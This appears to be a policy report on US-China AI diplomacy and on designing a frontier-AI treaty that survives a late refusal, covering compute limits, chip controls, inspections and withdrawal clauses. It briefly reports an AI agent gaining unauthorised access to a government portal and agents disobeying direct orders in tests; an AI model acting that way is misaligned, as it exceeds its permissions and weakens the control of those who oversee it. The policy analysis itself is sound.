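At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

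Vice-President JD Vance, who had taken office three weeks earlier, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The previous American government had signed a similar declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, so the change of government is the most obvious explanation for the American refusal.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason. Its government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with AI's threat to national security. Critics suspected that Britain was trying to please Washington, which the government denied. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which gives some support to its stated reason but would also have pleased Washington.

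If Britain and the United States meant what they said, no rewording could easily have satisfied both, because Britain wanted more substance and Vance was warning against regulation. Two important states refused the text at the end, but this was hardly a collapse, because the others could issue the declaration without them. Even with their signatures, it would have committed nobody to much.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

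In September 2026, the United States and China held their first official talks on AI under Trump and Xi as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House describes the dialogue as being about "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

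The summit set no limits on AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that it produced no major breakthroughs on any subject. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It also describes a speech on 10 November in which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release.

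The channel may be useful, but little about it is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). An American government might not want to report such an incident to Beijing, especially if the weakness the agent exploited still existed elsewhere.

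The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it is uncertain whether it took place. EconoTimes still described it as forthcoming on 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. In an interview the next day, Bessent discussed military AI, chips and trade but did not mention a separate session on AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

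Bessent said in that interview that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one version he gave, humans would take part in "any military decisions", and in the other they would have to approve only "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second, since a single strike is rarely a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a commitment to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

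In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding goes further if it covers all major operations, but it is just as easy to abandon.

The two governments have no near-final text on frontier AI to dilute or refuse, so none of this is a late collapse. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, who thought before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging the risks to both countries. The summit met that modest standard. But if Fearon is right, goodwill at this stage is weak evidence of how either government would treat a text with real limits.

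### Who could stop an AI agreement

A treaty to limit frontier AI would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments to have much effect, because the leading developers are in the United States and their closest rivals are in China. Each country has a different set of people who could reject the treaty or persuade the government to reject it.

| | What they could stop | Position in autumn 2026 |
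|---|---|---|
| US president | Signing, sending a treaty to the Senate, or staying in it | Accepts talks and alerts, opposes limits that might cost the American lead |
| US Senate | A treaty, with 34 votes, but not an informal understanding | No treaty limiting frontier AI to consider |
| Chinese leadership | Any agreement, at any stage | Wants dialogue, rejects rules meant to contain China |
| Chip makers | Nothing formally, but they can lobby against limits on sales | Nvidia wants to sell to China |
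| Frontier developers | Nothing formally, but governments need their knowledge and cooperation | Several leaders want stricter rules |
| Courts | Private agreements between companies, and some EU agreements | An American antitrust case began in September |

Trump has the most power over the outcome for now. He dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, yet accepted the dialogue later the same month. He therefore seems willing to exchange information but not to slow down American companies. That could change after a serious incident, or when a new president takes office in January 2029. Officials below him also disagree with each other. Bessent had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over restrictions on chips, but said in November that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. If so, neither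 department can veto an agreement on its own, though either could delay carrying it out.

The Senate votes only if the president chooses a treaty or an agreement that needs new laws. The incident channel needed no vote, so a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped the Iran deal.

In China the Communist Party's leadership decides, and the legislature is very unlikely to reject a treaty that the leadership wants. An involuntary defection of the kind the Senate nearly caused in 1996 is therefore less likely there. But with few public debates to follow, other governments would find it harder to tell that Beijing's position was changing. The ministries still affect how an agreement develops. The first AI dialogue took place within the commerce ministry's trade talks, so AI is now discussed alongside tariffs. In September the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months,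 so a dispute over imports could easily interrupt the AI talks. Either side could also demand trade concessions in return for continuing them.

Chips are the most likely subject of such a demand. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has long lobbied for looser controls. In September Trump was consulting Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time. Nvidia is not a veto player, because a treaty does not legally need its consent, but it has had the attention of Trump, who is one. A treaty that tracked chips would also need the cooperation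 of Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones.

### Developers who ask to slow down

Some of the companies that a treaty would regulate have asked for tighter rules. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in an essay arguing for slower development that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

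In the same essay, Amodei said the United States should keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times compared his plan to a Cold War playbook. His position is coherent, since a larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. But the bargaining would be hard, because the chip controls that might make a slowdown acceptable in Washington give Beijing a reason to reject it.

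The developers' support is also untested. A company risks little by asking for regulation in general terms, and each would benefit most if its competitors slowed down first. Mistral and Aleph Alpha resisted the European rules in 2023, when the rules were about to become specific, and American developers might do the same once a draft treaty specifies whose training runs must stop. Optimists have a better precedent in the chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

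American antitrust law is also an obstacle to the companies slowing down together without a government order, because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

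The subscribers may find their case hard to prove. Courts usually want evidence that competitors made a commitment to one another, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of that. Even so, the threat of a suit could discourage companies from discussing the details that a workable slowdown would require. A treaty implemented through national law would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal.

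Until governments pass such a law, the companies would benefit from clearer advice on what they may discuss. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

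## Designing an AI safety treaty that survives late defection

Researchers have proposed several agreements to limit frontier AI, though no government has adopted one. They have worked out the limits and inspections in some detail, but written much less about what would happen if the United States or China refused to join at the last moment.

### Four proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Its researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do so safely, because they fear it would otherwise cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to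 train an AI.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the training in advance |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered its training. People could keep using such models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale without an exemption.

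Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared data centre under inspection. A developer with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so smaller groups could stay unmonitored at little risk. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. American courts might object to this ban. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules violate free speech.

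At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. The draft has no article on entry into force. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every state that negotiated the agreement would have to ratify it before it took effect, so even a small one could block it.

The United States and China would keep their vetoes after the treaty took effect. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so either government could delay the other's AI companies to win a trade concession. Each could also block a short-notice inspection of its own suspected sites, because these inspections need the whole council's consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes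 to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect secret projects, but an agency that found a suspicious building might have no legal way to get inspectors inside.

A conditional treaty would let developers continue unless testers found a serious danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that national AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause work on it. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used, and inspectors could visit data centres. The paper sets no number for the threshold, but the earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be effective only if both the United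 States and China joined.

Governments should find this easier to sign, since nobody has to stop training on the first day. But a government could still refuse to stop later, by pressing its institute not to find an unacceptable risk. Test results would rarely settle the matter, because current tests cannot certify a system as safe, according to Britain's institute. Foreign institutes might also lack the security clearance to examine a model closely, and would then have to trust the findings of the developer's own country.

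In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas recommend a framework convention with some firm duties from the start. It would ban the kinds of AI that most governments already consider unacceptable, include at least a basic system for checking compliance, and list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Countries that met its standards could get better access to each other's markets. Villalobos and Maas do not propose a compute limit or specify how many ratifications the convention would need.

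A late refusal would do the least damage to a parent treaty with separate protocols, because a government could reject one protocol and stay in the rest. Villalobos and Maas recognise that governments might ratify the vague parent treaty and refuse the protocols that give it effect. Protocols can also take a long time. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force about eleven years after the climate convention did, although the Montreal Protocol followed its parent treaty on the ozone layer by only about four months. Even if a treaty obliges governments to negotiate a protocol by a deadline, they may fail to agree on one.

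*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Other governments might then need fewer intrusive inspections, which would remove one common reason for refusing a treaty late. But they would still have to check that no unrestricted agents remained in use. The restriction might also fail, since agents have disobeyed direct orders in tests. The proposal has no compute limit or ratification rule, and it mainly covers agents that governments use, while private companies train most frontier models. It could make another treaty easier to accept, but it would not bind a country that refused to sign.

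### Do the lessons of older treaties carry over?

Borrowing rules from older treaties makes sense only if three claims are true:

1. Late collapses have recurring causes.
2. Treaty rules can change the incentives behind them.
3. The same rules would work in an AI treaty.

Scholars still disagree about why individual treaties failed. They have several rival explanations for the collapse of the biological weapons protocol, and nobody knows exactly how much American threats contributed to the delay of the shipping deal. Negotiators can hardly design a treaty around causes nobody has established, but they can often see where a refusal could come from without knowing the motive. India could keep the test ban out of force, whatever its reasons, because it was one of the 44 states that had to ratify it. The claim about why treaties fail is therefore stronger if it refers to recurring opportunities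 to refuse rather than recurring motives.

Rules may also matter less than they seem to, because governments that badly want a treaty may both write strong rules and ratify quickly. The study of 128 arms control agreements found no clear link between verification rules and ratification. But some rules work without changing anyone's mind. Iran, North Korea and Syria opposed the Arms Trade Treaty in both March and April 2013, but in April a majority vote was enough to adopt it. The evidence is weaker for rules meant to persuade reluctant governments to join, such as trade bans, because the ozone treaty also offered money, which may have been what persuaded them.

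The claim that these rules would work for AI is the hardest to defend, because two countries dominate the technology, it changes quickly, and companies can relocate.

### Two vetoes that no threshold can remove

The Arms Trade Treaty could take effect with any 50 states, but an AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out much of the development it was meant to limit. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the consent of the United States and China matters far more than any other country's.

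Negotiators can still avoid creating more vetoes by requiring ratification only from the United States, China and perhaps a few countries that make chips, and letting everyone else join later. Washington and Beijing could also ratify on the same day, as the head of the test ban organisation has suggested for that treaty, so that neither could exploit being last. Neither measure would help if one of the two governments did not want the treaty.

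### Limits that weaken during ratification

A compute limit becomes less strict as developers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to go from signature to entry into force. After four years at that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model as capable as one that took about 8 × 10²⁵ when negotiators wrote the limit. That is eight times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. To allow no more capability than they had intended, governments would have to cut the limit to about 1.2 × 10²² before the treaty took effect.

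Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by about a factor of seven. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent such advances, but it would not apply while governments were still ratifying the treaty.

The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep the change. If either government wanted looser limits, it could therefore let each change expire and wait for better methods to weaken the existing limits. Negotiators could instead have the limits fall every year unless both governments voted to stop the reduction, much as amendments to the shipping treaty take effect unless enough members object. But some governments might refuse to ratify limits that tightened automatically, and a schedule based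 on past progress could prove too strict or too loose.

The draft focuses on training partly because 2025 models did not seem able to do much AI research. AI agents now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A treaty written today would also have to control what developers do with models they have already trained, and Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive inspections.

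### Companies can move, but chips are harder to get

An AI company, unlike an army, can move abroad to escape a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employed about 5,000 researchers in 2025 and that only a few hundred people were critical to building frontier models. A group that small could emigrate within weeks and take copies of its models.

It would still need tens of thousands of chips, which are much easier to control. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies supply most of the special memory that AI chips need. Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000, though finding fewer than 100 chips would be hard. Inspectors can also tell AI chips from those in phones,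 partly by their large memory. This makes AI chips more like the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol controlled than like greenhouse gases, which come from almost every product.

The draft agreement would normally forbid members from selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside it. This could work well against a smaller country that hoped to attract AI companies by staying out, because that country would have few other suppliers.

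Threatening to withhold chips would have less effect on China, since the United States already denies it the best ones. New US controls on rented chips are stricter than the draft treaty, which would let outsiders rent chips in member countries under supervision. If Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are turning to domestic chips, the threat will be even weaker under a later treaty.

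China would gain from joining, because the draft presumes that members may sell each other chips. But this would undo export controls that American governments have spent years building, so the United States could refuse to join. A compromise might put the chips in a third country, where other members could seize them if China left. Scher and colleagues also mention off switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. Each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

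A chip ban against the United States is hardly credible, because American companies design most AI chips, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands depend on American military support. Another problem is that China would probably object if Taiwan signed the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

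### How long the limits last and how a country leaves

Strict limits would also prevent beneficial uses of AI, so governments will want to know how the limits would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit clauses of earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. Most only set rules for a country that wanted to leave, and none listed conditions under which the agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose.

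Finke proposes a five-year compute limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and member governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

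The proposal leaves the conditions until later because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Members could raise the limit after a period without serious AI accidents, for example, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. A good record under the limit would also be weak evidence that AI would be safe without it. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether the danger has passed.

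This arrangement postpones one possible refusal until the fifth year, when a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse the extension after rejecting every proposed condition. Finke suggests the members could let a smaller group decide if unanimity looked unlikely. They could also keep the limits in place until everyone agreed to raise them, but that would let a single government maintain them indefinitely, and cautious governments might not join on those terms.

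A member could also leave after four months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its vital interests. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned construction of a much larger, gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

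Under this reasoning, a departing member is protected from outsiders, but the remaining members have little protection from the member that leaves. The United States and China already have large data centres, so they would not need to build anything. On the same assumptions that give two years for 16 chips, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Either country could therefore break the limit on the day its notice ran out.

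To address this danger, Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give twelve months' notice and to destroy or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. These threats might be credible against a small state, but attacking the United States or China would risk nuclear war. A great power might also refuse to sign a treaty that it could leave only by giving up its AI industry. The shorter notice period would be easier to accept but would give the other members less warning.

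### Losing a great power a month before signature

Suppose forty governments, including the United States, China and the main chip-making countries, have finished a text with limits like those of Scher and colleagues. One month before they are due to sign it, the United States or China refuses. The consequences depend on what the negotiators have already agreed.

| Design | Who gains | Who is exposed | What others can verify |
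|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty needs both countries | The refusing country, which can ask for concessions | Everyone, since no limits apply | Only what intelligence agencies can find |
| Both already apply interim limits for a year | The refusing country, if it resumes training first | Any country that keeps its limits after the other stops | Declared data centres, while governments still admit inspectors |
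| The others continue alone | Developers in the refusing country | Members whose own developers have stopped | Members' data centres and chip sales |
| Limits begin after an agreed warning sign | Leading developers, who can continue until then | Everyone, if the tests miss the danger | Tests and incidents in member countries |

If the treaty takes effect only when both countries sign, neither has to stop training alone, and without that protection they might not negotiate seriously. But a country that refuses to sign can then demand large concessions. The others could offer it one to find out whether it wants better terms or no treaty at all. They would have little time, because training would continue while they bargained.

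Interim limits would leave useful information behind even if they collapsed. Governments that had followed the draft's timetable would have listed their large groups of chips within 120 days and updated the lists every 90 days. Inspectors would know the sites, and intelligence agencies could use the lists to notice later changes. A fixed expiry date would also make the limits easier to defend at home, but, as Finke points out, developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to expand. An American president might not need Senate approval for such limits, but might need a new law to force private companies to obey them.

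A coalition would cope better if China refused than if the United States did. Without China, the other members would still have the leading developers and most of the chip supply. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the coalition could pause for roughly that long before Chinese developers caught up, or longer if chip controls slowed them. If the United States refused, the leading developers would be outside the treaty, and China would be unlikely to stop while they continued. The remaining countries could regulate the AI they bought and used, but they could do little to limit frontier development.

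Governments could sign a treaty that requires them to stop training only if a specific warning sign appears later. They would have to choose a sign that is hard to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion of a controlled trial to test whether a model helps people without expertise make a biological weapon. The trial would be more convincing than a written test, because a model that can answer questions about biology is not necessarily dangerous, although one that cannot is probably safe in this respect.

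A late refusal is less likely under this design because signing puts little burden on the leading companies at first. But a government that signed could still refuse to stop when the warning sign appeared, and by then its developers would already have built the dangerous model. If the United States or China refused even to sign, only the other countries would be bound to stop.

None of the four designs would keep strict limits on frontier training after an American refusal. The parts most likely to survive are those that do not require anyone to stop training, such as lists of chips, warnings about incidents and shared testing methods. Governments will sometimes pay for such systems, as they have for the test ban's monitoring network, which has operated for decades even though the treaty is not in force. Negotiators could put these parts in a separate agreement that takes effect before the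 limits are ready.

Scher and colleagues sketch a similar sequence. In their second stage, the United States and China would set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. The warning channel the two governments agreed to in September 2026 fits the first of these measures. Binding limits would come only after further negotiations and trials of inspection methods.

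### The case for waiting

Some sceptics think governments should not try to negotiate a broad treaty before a crisis. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States has little reason to want one, since it can regulate its own companies without foreign help. American officials would distrust any agreement that China led. Both countries would also have to show outsiders confidential details of their most valuable technology. Smaller countries have little influence over either.

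Governments might stop supporting even a text that suited them all. Leicht expects them to change their minds repeatedly as they learn what AI can do. Officials might spend two years negotiating about deepfakes and jobs, and national leaders might then decide that AI is mainly a military matter and discard the result. The EU's AI Act nearly failed in a similar way when ChatGPT made a technical subject political.

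Leicht therefore expects governments to make narrow deals after something goes wrong, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. Researchers should prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt separately in an emergency meeting. They should also make sure officials in countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, understand the technology before then.

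Events since then support much of this. The United States and China have been more willing to cooperate than Leicht expected, but they have not agreed to any limits on training. President Trump's wish to preserve the American lead also fits the argument about incentives.

The urgency of a threat may help governments reach an agreement, but it did not stop their successors from abandoning two that Leicht cites, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. The naval powers signed the 1922 treaty after their arms race had become too expensive, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was ending it. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Leicht also warns that leaders acting in haste can ignore experts and make lasting mistakes, as they did at Versailles in 1919.

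Waiting would also make an AI agreement harder to verify. Chips would spread to more places, governments might build secret data centres, and inspectors might have to monitor dangerous models that already existed. Leaders could agree on a limit quickly, but the tools for checking it would take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip controls that could resist tampering by a capable state. If a crisis came before those controls were ready, governments would have to keep inspectors in the data centres or switch the chips off.
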